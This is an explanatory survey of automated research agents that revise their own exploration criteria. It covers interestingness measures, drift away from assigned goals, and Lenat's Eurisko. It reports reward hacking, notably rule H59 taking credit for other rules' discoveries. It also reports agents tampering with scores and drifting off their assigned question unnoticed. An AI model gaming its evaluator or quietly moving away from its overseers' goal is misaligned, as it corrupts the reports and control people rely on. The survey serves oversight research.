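# Oversight of automated research agents that revise their own exploration criteria

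## What an exploration criterion is and how an agent can revise it

A research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results over many steps, with little human direction. Most current ones consist of a large language model and a program that lets the model write code, start training runs or simulations, and read the results. One of the simplest is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the result improves. It repeats this about a hundred times overnight.

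An automated research agent can think of many more experiments than it can run. Writing a candidate program is quick, but running it can take hours or days of computing (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Research Preference Models*). The agent therefore needs an exploration criterion, a written or implicit standard for ranking what to investigate next. Fixing this criterion in advance is hard because the promising directions in long projects "are not known in advance and change over time" (*AutoScientists*, 2026), and many agents change their criterion as they go. Criterion revision means any such change, good or bad. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, described an early example, Eurisko, a program whose rules of thumb about what to explore also helped it find new rules of thumb.

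### Goal, proxy, evaluator, criterion

The assigned goal is what the people responsible for the research want it to find out or achieve. Usually no program can compute it directly, so the system works with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The evaluator is the part of the system that scores finished experiments. The agent uses the exploration criterion earlier, to decide which experiments to run.

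In Karpathy's system, three of the four have a specific location. The instructions are in a text file written by a human. The proxy is a number that measures how badly the trained model predicts text it did not train on (lower is better). The evaluator is in a file that the agent may not modify. The exploration criterion, which is whatever makes the agent try a new learning rate before a new batch size, is somewhere inside the language model and not in any file.

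Foster and colleagues made the criterion a separate component, so they could measure how much it matters by itself. At each step, their agent drafted 15 candidate solutions to a machine-learning task and ran only one. Picking that one at random gave an average score of 0.684 over 20 tasks, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The average rose to 0.711 when a language model compared the candidates' plans and code and picked the most promising, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first. For comparison, the researchers ran all the candidates at each step without counting the extra computation against the agent. Keeping the candidate with the best validation score, which the agent can see, gave 0.748, and keeping the one with the best hidden test score gave 0.759. The small gap between these two averages is a rough sign that selecting by validation score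 lost little on these tasks, which have clean metrics.

A criterion of that sort is meant to predict the proxy. Other choices have no score to predict, such as which unexplained failure to examine more closely or when to abandon a line of work. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, argue that such judgements of direction cannot be derived from the metric. An earlier loop of theirs, used to study how simulated four-legged robots navigate around obstacles, kept choosing small refinements of its current best configuration.

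Relying on the proxy for everything is also risky because a measure can lose its value as a measure once it becomes the target of optimisation (Goodhart's law). An agent that pushes hard enough on a proxy will eventually find ways to raise it that do nothing for the goal. The crudest way is to tamper with the scoring. To prevent this, the system in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) measures every score outside the code that its agents may edit, so an agent cannot just print a better number. This separate evaluation protects the score but does not control which experiments the agent chooses to run.

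### A minimal formal picture

At step t the agent has a set of options and a history h_t, which holds what it has observed, reasoned and done so far (the notation follows a survey of agentic reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026)). Its criterion c_t gives every option x a number, and the agent picks the x that maximises

c_t(x, h_t).

Between one step and the next, an update rule U can turn the criterion into a new one:

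c_(t+1) = U(c_t, h_t).

The goal G appears in neither line. People set it from outside, and it affects the loop only through what they put into the instructions, the first criterion, the update rule and the evaluator. Nothing in the two lines ensures that c_t continues to serve G.

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes what an ideal update rule would achieve using two nested problems. An inner loop searches for the candidate x*(λ) that does best under the criterion λ, and an outer loop chooses λ so that x*(λ) does best under an external evaluation Φ, which may come from a simulation, a laboratory experiment or some broader goal. By this standard, a revision is an improvement if what the agent finds under the new criterion is better according to Φ. Dong presents this as a norm, and warns that an agent doesn't solve the nested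 problem just by writing itself new objectives.

In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) built an outer loop that writes new scoring functions because fixed ones are imperfect proxies for what scientists want. The weak spot is Φ, which also has to be computable if the outer loop is to run by itself, and is then another proxy. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) objects that optimising the objective itself moves the problem of specifying the right target, and the temptation to game it, up one level without removing either.

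### An invented example

Suppose a team asks an agent why a small language model gives in to users' false beliefs, a habit called sycophancy. The agent rates each possible experiment from 0 to 1 on how much it would reveal about the cause, how novel it is and how easy it is, then adds the ratings with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Experiment A retrains the model on several mixes of data to find which ones produce sycophancy. Experiment B presents the same false claims to the model in fifty wordings and counts how often it gives in.

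| Experiment | Information about the cause | Novelty | Ease | Score at 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score at 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

With the first set of weights, the agent runs A. If a few training runs then crash and the agent responds by changing its weights to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, B scores much higher than A. The team's question and the facts about the two experiments haven't changed, but the agent will now measure how often the model gives in, which does little to explain why it gives in.

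The agent did not necessarily do anything wrong. The team might have asked for this change if it had just lost most of its computing budget. Drift refers only to revisions that move the work away from the assigned goal and that the people responsible have not knowingly accepted.

### Four kinds of change

An observer who sees only that the agent switched from A to B cannot tell what changed inside it, because different internal changes can produce the same switch.

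The criterion may not have changed at all. Say the agent has already run A. A repeat would reveal little about the cause (0.2, perhaps) and would hardly be novel (0.1), so under the original weights A now scores 0.18 and B leads with its old 0.48. Only the history has moved. Search programs rely on this effect all the time. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, which looks for faster algorithms for a standard class of logic puzzles, each earlier design gets a priority of

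r + 0.1 × √N / (1 + n),

where r is its quality on a scale from 0 to 1, n counts how much the search has already built on it, and N is the sum of those counts over all designs. With N at 100, a top design (r = 1) that the search has used nine times gets 1.1, and a mediocre one (r = 0.3) that it has never used gets 1.3. The agent turns to the mediocre design, and it does so under a formula that stays the same from start to finish. This is not criterion revision.

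The weights can change, as they did in the invented case. They also change in the puzzle search, where r comes from a vote among many scoring functions, 42 by the end. A function's vote counts for more if its rankings agree with those of the others, and its weight shrinks by a tenth each round. A supervising language model can also raise or lower the weight of individual functions. Over the search, it lowered the weight of the early functions, which extrapolated from small puzzles, and favoured performance on large ones. The human goal, an efficient solver, stayed the same, and the shift looks sensible because a solver that is fast on small puzzles may be slow on large ones.

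Third, the agent might rewrite the criterion to include new terms or rules. In the invented case, it might replace "information about the cause" with "number of wordings covered". *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) compared rewriting with adjustment on Karpathy's training task. One outer loop could only adjust the search, by freezing settings that the agent had tried three times without gain and passing along advice about neglected ones. Another read the search's source code and wrote new mechanisms into it, such as a manager for tabu search, which bars a program from going back over recent moves. The plain agent improved the proxy by 0.009 on average, the agent with adjustment by 0.006, and the agent with both outer loops by 0.045. Each version had only three runs, and one run with both loops gained just 0.011, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The new mechanisms seem to have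 helped by forcing the agent into directions that the language model otherwise avoided.

Finally, the agent can rewrite the update rule U. For example, the sycophancy agent might replace its original rule, "change the weights only when a result contradicts a forecast", with "raise the weight on ease after any three failures". The edit would not immediately change any rankings, so someone who inspected the criterion that evening would notice nothing, but the weights would begin to change a week later.

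Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built agents that can edit their own code, including the code that makes the edits. In a side experiment, they also let the agents edit the rule that chooses which earlier version of the agent to build on next. The rule initially chose at random. In all five runs, the agents replaced it within a few iterations with formulas that add a bonus for little-explored versions to a measure of performance. In several runs, they then added a line that updates the formula, multiplying the weight on exploration by 1.4 whenever scores stop varying. The rewritten rules scored 0.491 on average on the test tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for a formula the researchers designed by hand, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

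These distinctions are less firm in theory than they look. If U is fixed, the history determines every update it makes, so the criterion and all its updates could be combined into one larger criterion that never changes and takes the history as input. Only the first kind of change would then remain. In practice, the distinctions depend on how the system is built. If the weights or the formula are stored in a file, a reviewer can compare Monday's version with Friday's.

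### A criterion that is written nowhere

Many language-model agents have no file that states their exploration criterion. The model reads its notes and chooses the next experiment, and its criterion shows only in those choices. Its parameters may stay frozen for the whole project while its notes grow, and it may choose differently after a discouraging result. There may be no fact anyone could look up to determine whether it applied its old criterion to new facts or adopted a new criterion.

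These choices can be studied. For *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) made 80 pairs of possible next steps for 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each pair had one step that the paper's authors had recommended and one borrowed from a similar paper. Eight models chose from each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Depending on the model, they chose the recommended step both times in 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs and the borrowed one both times in 15.0 to 36.2 percent. In the remaining pairs, between an eighth and somewhat over a quarter, the choice changed with the order of the options, so it is hard to say that the model was applying any criterion.

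The steady disagreements look more like an exploration criterion. When the researchers reworded the prompt in four ways, between 67 and 80 percent of these disagreements persisted, depending on the wording. Two Gemini models, however, kept only about half of theirs without the statement of the research goal, so their preferences seem to have depended partly on how they read the goal. The disagreements don't show that the models are wrong, since ten people who tried some of the same pairs sided with the authors only 61 percent of the time.

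Dong notes that many different objectives can explain the same behaviour, which limits any attempt to infer an agent's standard from its choices. An agent that picks B over A may care mostly about ease, or it may believe it has already learned all it can from A. Asking it the same questions at the start of a project and again halfway through could reveal that its preferences have changed, but the answers alone would not show why.

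### Why revision matters

People still decide what AI research is for. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents choose experiments, cites a risk assessment in which the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas. But the same developers report that agents support a rapidly growing number of experiments, and as agents make more of the small decisions about what to try next, people can check fewer of them. An agent whose criterion has shifted can run every experiment competently and report each result honestly without answering the question it was given. If the goal has a good measure, measuring the outcome reveals the failure. Much of the research on making AI systems behave as intended has no such measure, including research on why a model gives in to false beliefs.

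## Ways to compute how interesting a result is

The agent in the sycophancy example ranked its experiments with invented ratings for novelty and for information about the cause. A working agent needs a way to estimate how much a concept, result or question deserves further work. This estimate is usually called interestingness, and researchers have tried to compute it since the 1970s. Most attempts take one of four approaches. Some programs score properties such as novelty with formulas that a programmer wrote. Others measure how fast their own predictions improve, and others measure how far a result changes their beliefs. More recent programs ask a language model what people would find interesting.

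### Formulas written by hand

Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000), in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compared five programs that invent mathematical concepts and propose conjectures about them. The five include AM, Eurisko's predecessor, which gave numerical worths to its concepts and tasks; Graffiti, which proposes inequalities about graphs (networks of points and lines); and HR, Colton's program, which began with groups, a kind of algebraic structure.

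Applicability is the share of a program's stored examples that fit a concept. If the examples are the numbers from 1 to 100, prime numbers score 0.25 and even primes score 0.01. HR's novelty score for a concept falls as more concepts sort the examples into the same classes, and its complexity score falls as more earlier concepts go into the definition. For a conjecture that two definitions pick out the same things, HR calculates surprisingness as the share of all the concepts used in the definitions that went into only one of them. If one definition rests on four concepts and the other on five, with three in common, there are six concepts in total, three of them unshared, and the score is 0.5. Two definitions with no concepts in common would score 1. HR adds up several measures of a concept, using weights that the user sets.

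One problem with such formulas is that the same measurement can justify either a high or a low ranking. One program might rank even primes low because it can find only one example, while another might rank them high because that lone example lets it conjecture that 2 is the only even prime. The programs also have to score a concept as soon as they invent it, whereas mathematicians may need decades to find out whether it matters. Even so, the approach produced real mathematics. HR found 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences, and more than 60 graph theory papers investigate Graffiti's conjectures. Part of Graffiti's success came from its developer's decision to have it look for a kind of inequality that graph theorists already found hard and useful.

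Colton and colleagues also separate measures that judge finished results from measures that steer the search, though the same formula can do both. HR first used complexity to hide the less readable results from the user, later to choose which concepts to build on, and finally to limit how deep the search could go. In the terms used earlier, the formula moved from the evaluator into the exploration criterion. A bad formula does more harm there, because a user who distrusts a filter can look at what it removed but can't look at concepts beyond the depth limit, since HR never creates them.

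### Learning progress and the noise trap

Formulas of this kind need a programmer who knows the field. A more general approach looks at the learner itself, and its simplest version rewards an agent for whatever it predicts badly. Schmidhuber built such agents in 1990, on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. If θ_t stands for the agent's predictive model at time t, and e(θ_t) for the model's error on what the agent observes next, the reward is

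r_t = e(θ_t).

Suppose an agent's reward is its prediction error, and it can watch either a fair coin or a light that blinks in a fixed pattern. The best forecast for the coin is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. For the light, the error might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0 as the agent learns the pattern. After one look at the light, the reward is 0.5 for the coin and 0.3 for the light, so the agent switches to the coin and stays there. The literature calls this noise trap the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows only static. A research agent could fall into it by studying a change to a training recipe whose effect is smaller than the random variation between runs, because it would fail to predict the result of every repeat.

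The remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the improvement in the prediction:

r_t = e(θ_t) − e(θ_(t+1)),

where θ_(t+1) is the model after it has learned from the observation. The coin now pays nothing on average. The light pays 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and then it too pays nothing and the agent moves on.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) restates the idea in terms of data compression. An observer that finds a regularity in its data can store the data in fewer bits, and the interestingness of the data is the rate at which that number falls. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, shortens the description of many observations of falling objects. An agent in a dark room makes no compression progress because it can already predict everything it will see, and an agent in front of white noise makes none because there is no regularity to find. *Interestingness as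 an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that the size of the model must be counted along with the size of the compressed data, because otherwise a program could appear to compress its data by memorising it.

Improvement is hard to measure because a single observation gives only a rough idea of how much error will remain once the agent has learned all it can. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network to estimate this remaining error for each situation, and rewards the agent for the current error minus the estimate. The second network's task is easier because it only needs to learn how predictable a situation is, not what will happen in it. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events, the agent learned a more accurate model faster than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting rarely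 seen places. A grid world is much simpler than a laboratory, though, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) described reliable exploration in the presence of such noise as an open problem.

One weakness of learning progress is that what counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical program, although a short algorithm produces all of them. An agent too weak to make progress on a hard question therefore gets the same signal from it as from random noise.

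The measure also comes too late for an exploration criterion to use when choosing experiments, because an agent knows how much it learned from an experiment only after running it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress can predict future progress. In an abstract model of compression, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, and tests on three very simple kinds of computer showed the same trend. An agent that applied this rule would abandon long-stalled questions, including ones that the people in charge still want answered.

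The formula also doesn't refer to an assigned goal. Schmidhuber acknowledged that many systems exist to solve problems set from outside, and assumed that a better explanation of past data can only help with them. That may hold for an agent with unlimited time, but an agent with a fixed budget can spend it learning steadily about something useless, such as the quirks of its own logging software.

### Surprise as a change of belief

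A related measure asks how far a result changes what an observer believes. Suppose θ is the probability that the data support a hypothesis H, and the observer is unsure of θ, so that its belief is a distribution P(θ). The Bayesian surprise of a result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the belief afterwards and the belief before:

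BS(H) = D_KL( P(θ | result) ‖ P(θ) ).

The toss of a coin known to be fair is unpredictable, but its surprise is zero because it doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the coin. In principle, measuring surprise this way avoids the noise trap.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), a project led from the University of Massachusetts and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built a research agent around this measure. The agent receives a dataset but no question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses a language model as the observer whose beliefs it measures. To measure the belief before the model sees the result, the agent asks it n times whether the hypothesis is true. If k answers are yes, the belief is the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which peaks at k/n and narrows as n grows. The agent then shows the model the result, asks n more times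 and adds the new answers to the old ones.

If n = 10 and eight of the initial answers are yes, the belief is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. If the result goes against the hypothesis and all ten new answers are no, the belief becomes Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41, and the surprise is about 3.2. If the result confirms the hypothesis and all ten new answers are yes, the mean rises to 0.86 and the surprise is about 0.6. The agent ignores this second case because it counts a result as surprising only if the mean crosses 0.5 or lands exactly on it. Because old and new answers are added together, this threshold is hard to reach when the initial answers strongly agree. After ten initial yeses, nine noes out of ten would leave the mean at 0.55, and the agent would record no surprise.

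A tree search selects the earlier hypothesis to build on. It favours branches that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for branches it has seldom visited. The search was tested on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than simpler strategies and came first on 17 datasets.

Bayesian surprise measures how much a result changes a language model's beliefs, so the researchers also tested whether the hypotheses surprised people. Annotators with graduate training in science or engineering judged hypotheses from four versions of the agent, each with a different reward. When the reward was Bayesian surprise, 67 percent of the hypotheses surprised the annotators. The figure was 11 percent when the reward came from asking the model whether a result was surprising, 15 percent when it came from asking whether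 the hypothesis was interesting, and 21 percent when it came from asking about usefulness.

But the same study found almost no difference between the four rewards in how interesting or useful people found the hypotheses. Average ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.76 for interest and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to serve as rewards. Another explanation may be that a hypothesis can surprise people without being useful to them. Ai2 has since released a hosted version, and Majumder and Agarwal (2025, *AutoDS*) report that its users include researchers in cancer genomics and marine ecology.

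Selecting for surprising results also selects for mistakes, because a bug in the analysis can easily produce an unexpected result. Annotators judged about 98 percent of 175 sampled experiments valid and correctly implemented. That is reassuring, but the sample came from the whole search tree for one dataset, and errors would tend to be more common among the surprising results.

Another flaw is that the original agent measures every surprise against what the language model believed at the start, so it can count the same surprise repeatedly. After finding that a drug fails in adults, it could count the drug's failure in adults over 40 as a new surprise. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) corrects this by giving the model relevant earlier findings before asking for its belief. The number of surprises then fell by 37.5 percent, which suggests that more than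 a third of the original ones were partly repeats. On average over five domains, a search designed around the updated beliefs accumulated about 31 percent more of the surprise that remains after this correction.

### Asking a language model

None of these measures captures what scientists mean when they call a question worthwhile. *OMNI* (2023) proposed leaving the concept undefined and using a language model trained on a large amount of human writing to assess it. The system looks for tasks that an agent can learn and that the model rates as interesting. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), compares each new task with the most similar ones in a growing archive before the model assesses whether it is interestingly new.

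Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that such a model estimates what a person would want to learn next, which may not be what would help an artificial learner. This objection is weaker for a research agent that works for people, because it then matters more whether the model's judgement agrees with that of the relevant experts. Several recent studies have tested this.

The most favourable result comes from competition mathematics. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and twelve models to rate how interesting problems were. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 percent of the variation in the human averages. Ratings from one half of the human group accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the averages about as well as more people would have. But the study used only 18 problems,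 and the models seem to have reached their ratings differently from people. Difficulty accounted for 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings but at least 90 percent in the reasoning models', so an agent that relied on one of those models would mostly look for hard problems.

Research proposals are a harder test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected experienced researchers' opinions of proposals for AI safety experiments. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. The final test keeps 92 pairs for which a confident researcher saw a large difference in quality, and people agree on these an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal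 60 percent of the time, and the other models' results could be explained by chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Trehan and Chopra saw the same instability in their choices between next steps. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

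One can also compare what models propose with what researchers go on to do, which avoids relying on opinions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 percent as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often chose the same problems as human researchers, but rarely the same approach.

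This comparison is a doubtful measure of taste, because a good idea may be one that nobody else has had. Zhong and colleagues checked this by having eleven reviewers score 192 papers and proposals without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers put the chance of success at 71 for the human papers, 54 for proposals that matched a paper, and 47 for proposals that matched none. On average, then, the unmatched proposals were not good ideas that people had overlooked. But models that matched more human ideas did not consistently get higher ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and received the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and came close to the human papers in overall rating (47 against 49). Each model's rating is based on only about sixteen proposals, and the study left out the strongest models from Anthropic and Google.

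*rTaste* tested frontier models on a choice that research agents actually face, which of their own proposed experiments to run. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three model auditors judged the results. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model had written down first worked about as well, because the models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order. Models supplied every label, so the study measures how far models agree with each other, and a human panel might have preferred different experiments.

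Judging whether a proposal is sound is a narrower task than judging whether it is interesting, but models have trouble with that too. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,099 proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to *rTaste*, the models tested were strongly biased towards approval. A research agent with this bias would approve most of its own proposals, so its soundness criterion would have little effect.

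### Rankings that change without an edit

Colton and colleagues call a measure immediate if the program computes it once, and evolving if the program updates it as its theory grows. HR's complexity score is immediate, while its novelty score is evolving. For example, if the novelty score is 1 divided by the number of concepts that sort the examples in the same way, the first such concept starts at 1 and drops to 0.2 once there are five. Graffiti applies a similar rule to conjectures, keeping a new upper bound only if it is tighter than all earlier ones for at least one stored graph. An inequality that would have passed early on may therefore fail later.

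The same distinction applies to the newer measures.

| Measure | What changes the score while the rule stays the same | What would be an edit to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of a definition | Nothing | A new way of counting |
| Novelty | More concepts of the same kind | A new idea of what counts as the same kind |
| Learning progress | The learner has mastered the subject | A different measure of error |
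| Bayesian surprise with fixed starting beliefs | Nothing | A new threshold, or a new model as observer |
| Bayesian surprise with updated beliefs | Earlier findings | A new threshold, or a new model as observer |
| A language model's verdict against an archive | New entries in the archive | A new prompt or a new model |

Where the middle column has an entry, the agent's preferences shift as it works. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call interestingness a "moving target" because a learner stops learning from objects it once learned from. This kind of shift is not drift, because only the history has grown, as when the sycophancy agent had already run experiment A. Designers usually want it, since an agent whose rankings ignored its own findings would keep rediscovering them. One way to check is to apply Friday's rule to the history as it stood on Monday. If the result matches Monday's ranking, only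 the agent's knowledge has changed.

The surprise measure's move from fixed to updated beliefs would fail that check, though the researchers had a good reason to change the rule. A language model used as a judge can fail it without anyone editing a file. If the provider replaces the model behind the same name, the criterion changes even though the prompt stays the same.

An agent can also leave its assigned question without revising its criterion. Suppose the agent that studies sycophancy ranks experiments purely by learning progress. After two weeks, its predictions of when the model will give in to a false belief stop improving, although it still cannot explain why the model does so. Every experiment on the question then scores close to zero, and the agent turns to something else. The team made the mistake on the first day, when it approved a criterion that did not include its question.

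## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules of interest

People choose the measures of interestingness described so far, and each measure stays fixed while its scores change. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko (Greek for "I discover"), a program that could rewrite its own measures. He built it to overcome the limits of AM, his earlier program for inventing mathematical concepts.

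### AM and its fixed rules

AM started from elementary ideas about sets and looked for further concepts worth studying. It kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, each with a rating and a list of reasons. AM took the task with the highest rating and ran the rules that applied to it. As Greiner explains in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), a task could create a concept, fill in a property of an existing one, propose more tasks, or adjust the settings behind AM's estimates of interest. AM could therefore change its priorities as it worked, but it could not change its rules.

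The rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to define a looser version of any test that nearly always fails. Lenat's example is the test of whether two sets are equal, which takes an element of the first set, checks that the second set also contains it, removes it from both and repeats. AM loosened this test by dropping the check and removing any one element from each set. The new version succeeds when both sets run out together, which means they have the same number of elements. From there AM got to numbers, multiplication and primes, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

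After that, AM slowed down. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and edits that used to yield useful concepts rarely did. Its rules were about sets, so it had to keep treating numbers in terms of set theory. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed the slowdown on AM's inability to find new rules for the fields it had opened up. He responded by making rules another subject for the program to study.

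### Rules that the program could edit

When Lenat first let AM's rules modify one another, the results were nearly always useless. Each rule had an IF part and a THEN part, many of them more than a page of code. Over about six years he split this code into smaller labelled pieces, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Changes to these short pieces often produced another workable rule.

Eurisko stores each concept in a record called a unit, whose labelled properties are called slots. One unit describes the energy gun, a weapon in a war game that Eurisko later played. Its Worth slot estimates, from 0 to 1000, how useful energy guns are on ships. A separate slot, MyWorth, estimates how useful the unit itself has been to the program. Both began at 500. Worth fell to 100 after many simulated battles in which armour made ships immune to energy guns. MyWorth fell to 400 after Eurisko spent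 time comparing the guns with other weapons and learned little.

Each rule was also a unit, with slots for a quick test of whether it might apply, a slower test of whether it did, and, separately, actions such as defining a concept or adding a task. Rules could therefore examine, copy, alter and delete rules, including themselves, in the same way as they handled numbers or ships. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980) gives the example of a rule to destroy any unit that forces the program to keep too many statistics, which might one day apply to itself.

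Eurisko's exploration criterion was spread across its rules, their Worths and the ratings of its tasks. A fall in the Worth of energy guns changed a weight in that criterion. A new rule about ship design added a term to it, and a new rule about how to make rules changed how Eurisko would make later revisions.

### How it chose what to do next

Eurisko kept a separate agenda of tasks for each broad topic, such as number theory or games, whereas AM had only one agenda. Lenat wanted Eurisko to stay on a topic for a while because research often stalls between bursts of discovery, and a program that leaves at the first lull will find only superficial results in many fields. Eurisko could also change the topics. When an agenda held more than four times the average number of tasks, one rule recommended splitting it into about three. In one run, Eurisko gave the war game an agenda separate from other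 games, then merged the two again days later when it ran out of things to try.

Eurisko worked in three nested loops, which chose a topic, then a task within it, then a rule to apply to the task. Each loop selected something, carried it out and reviewed the result. Before starting the task at the top of an agenda, Eurisko checked whether the reasons for it were still good. If the task's rating fell below that of the next one, Eurisko put the task back in the list and checked the new top task. Afterwards it recorded the time used and what had succeeded, and decided whether the task deserved another attempt.

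*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) includes a log of a real run that shows this. A rule called H7 had proposed a task, rated 825, to find examples of perfect squares. The task stalled because Eurisko had no record of squaring any numbers. Another rule, H10, then proposed collecting such records, with the stalled task listed as the reason. Once Eurisko had 200 of them, it returned to the first task, now rated 412, and found 200 perfect squares. Each task had a field naming the rule to credit for it. The ratings changed during this episode only because the program had more records, so Eurisko was not revising its criterion.

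Lenat gave the program unusual independence from its user. A user's request went onto the agenda with a very high but finite rating, so another task could in principle come first. Eurisko responded quickly to interruptions only because it had rules for being courteous. Those rules were units like the others, so the program's deference to its user was also open to revision. In practice, a person could still stop the program and edit it by hand, as someone did with two of the rules during the logged run.

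### One revision from start to finish

Lenat describes in detail one change to a rule called H12. H12 had often been useful, and another rule called for generalising anything that had succeeded many times, so the task of generalising H12 went on an agenda. When Eurisko reached that task, several rules provided ways to do it. One detected that the quick test in H12 joined its conditions with AND, and made a copy of H12 with OR instead, so that meeting any one condition was enough.

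The copy passed the quick test far more often than the original, but it passed the slow test no more often. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 pass the quick test in H12, and 5 of those pass the slow test. With OR, 60 might pass the quick test, but only the same 5 would pass the slow test, so the program would run 50 extra slow tests for no gain.

Eurisko detected the failure and deleted the copy, leaving H12 unchanged. It then wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the copy. These included rules against replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, generalising a quick test, and changing the main connective in any slot. Most rules inferred from a single failure will be wrong or too broad, so Eurisko applied each new rule only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of the one about quick tests.

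The 1981 log contains code for a similar procedure. When the Worth of a unit that has produced a lot of useless material falls to 175 or below, the code applies a set of "hindsight" rules to the unit before deleting it. Lenat's story is therefore more than an idealised description, but he offers it as an example and does not count how often such lessons helped. The test also judged the copy only by how often it applied and how long it took to run, so a rule could pass and still lead the program away from what its user wanted to know.

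### H59 and other failures

One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat read the rule and could not see why it was so good, so he watched it run. Whenever the program produced a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for other rules' good work while contributing nothing itself.

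Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that does not serve what the score was meant to measure. In Eurisko the false score could also affect later work, because the program used Worth to choose between rules when other considerations were equal. The hack was possible because Eurisko's rules could alter the evaluator that assigned their credit. Even a simple rule like H59 could exploit this, and a program that generates many small rules and promotes those with high scores will sooner or later promote one that alters the score directly.

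Lenat found it hard to prevent tricks of this kind because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set apart a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify, an early example of a design that others have since defended with general arguments. He does not say what the layer contained or how he tested it.

Another rule, which arose during what Lenat calls an "ill-advised experiment", stated that all machine-made rules were terrible and that Eurisko should eliminate them. Since this rule was machine-made, it also applied to itself, and by luck Eurisko deleted it among the first. If it had come last on its own deletion list, it could have removed everything the program had learned about making rules, including the lessons from H12.

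Both failures involved the rules, but Lenat had also represented the nested loops as units so that Eurisko could improve its own control code. He reports that its attempts always produced bugs, which he attributes to the program's poor understanding of programming and learning. The representation did let Eurisko explain to a user what it was doing, and detect when a supposedly quick test had become slower than the full one or when it might be in an endless loop.

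Eurisko's edits to other code did little better. Lisp, the language Lenat used for Eurisko, has a fast test called EQ for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a slower one called EQUAL for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko identified EQ as a special case of EQUAL and began swapping the two in its own code. Most swaps from EQUAL to EQ created bugs and most swaps the other way were useless, although a few were improvements. At the level of control code, then, the program could modify itself without improving. The forum LessWrong's description of Eurisko as one of the first recursively self-improving systems is a fair account of what Lenat hoped for.

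### The fleet tournaments

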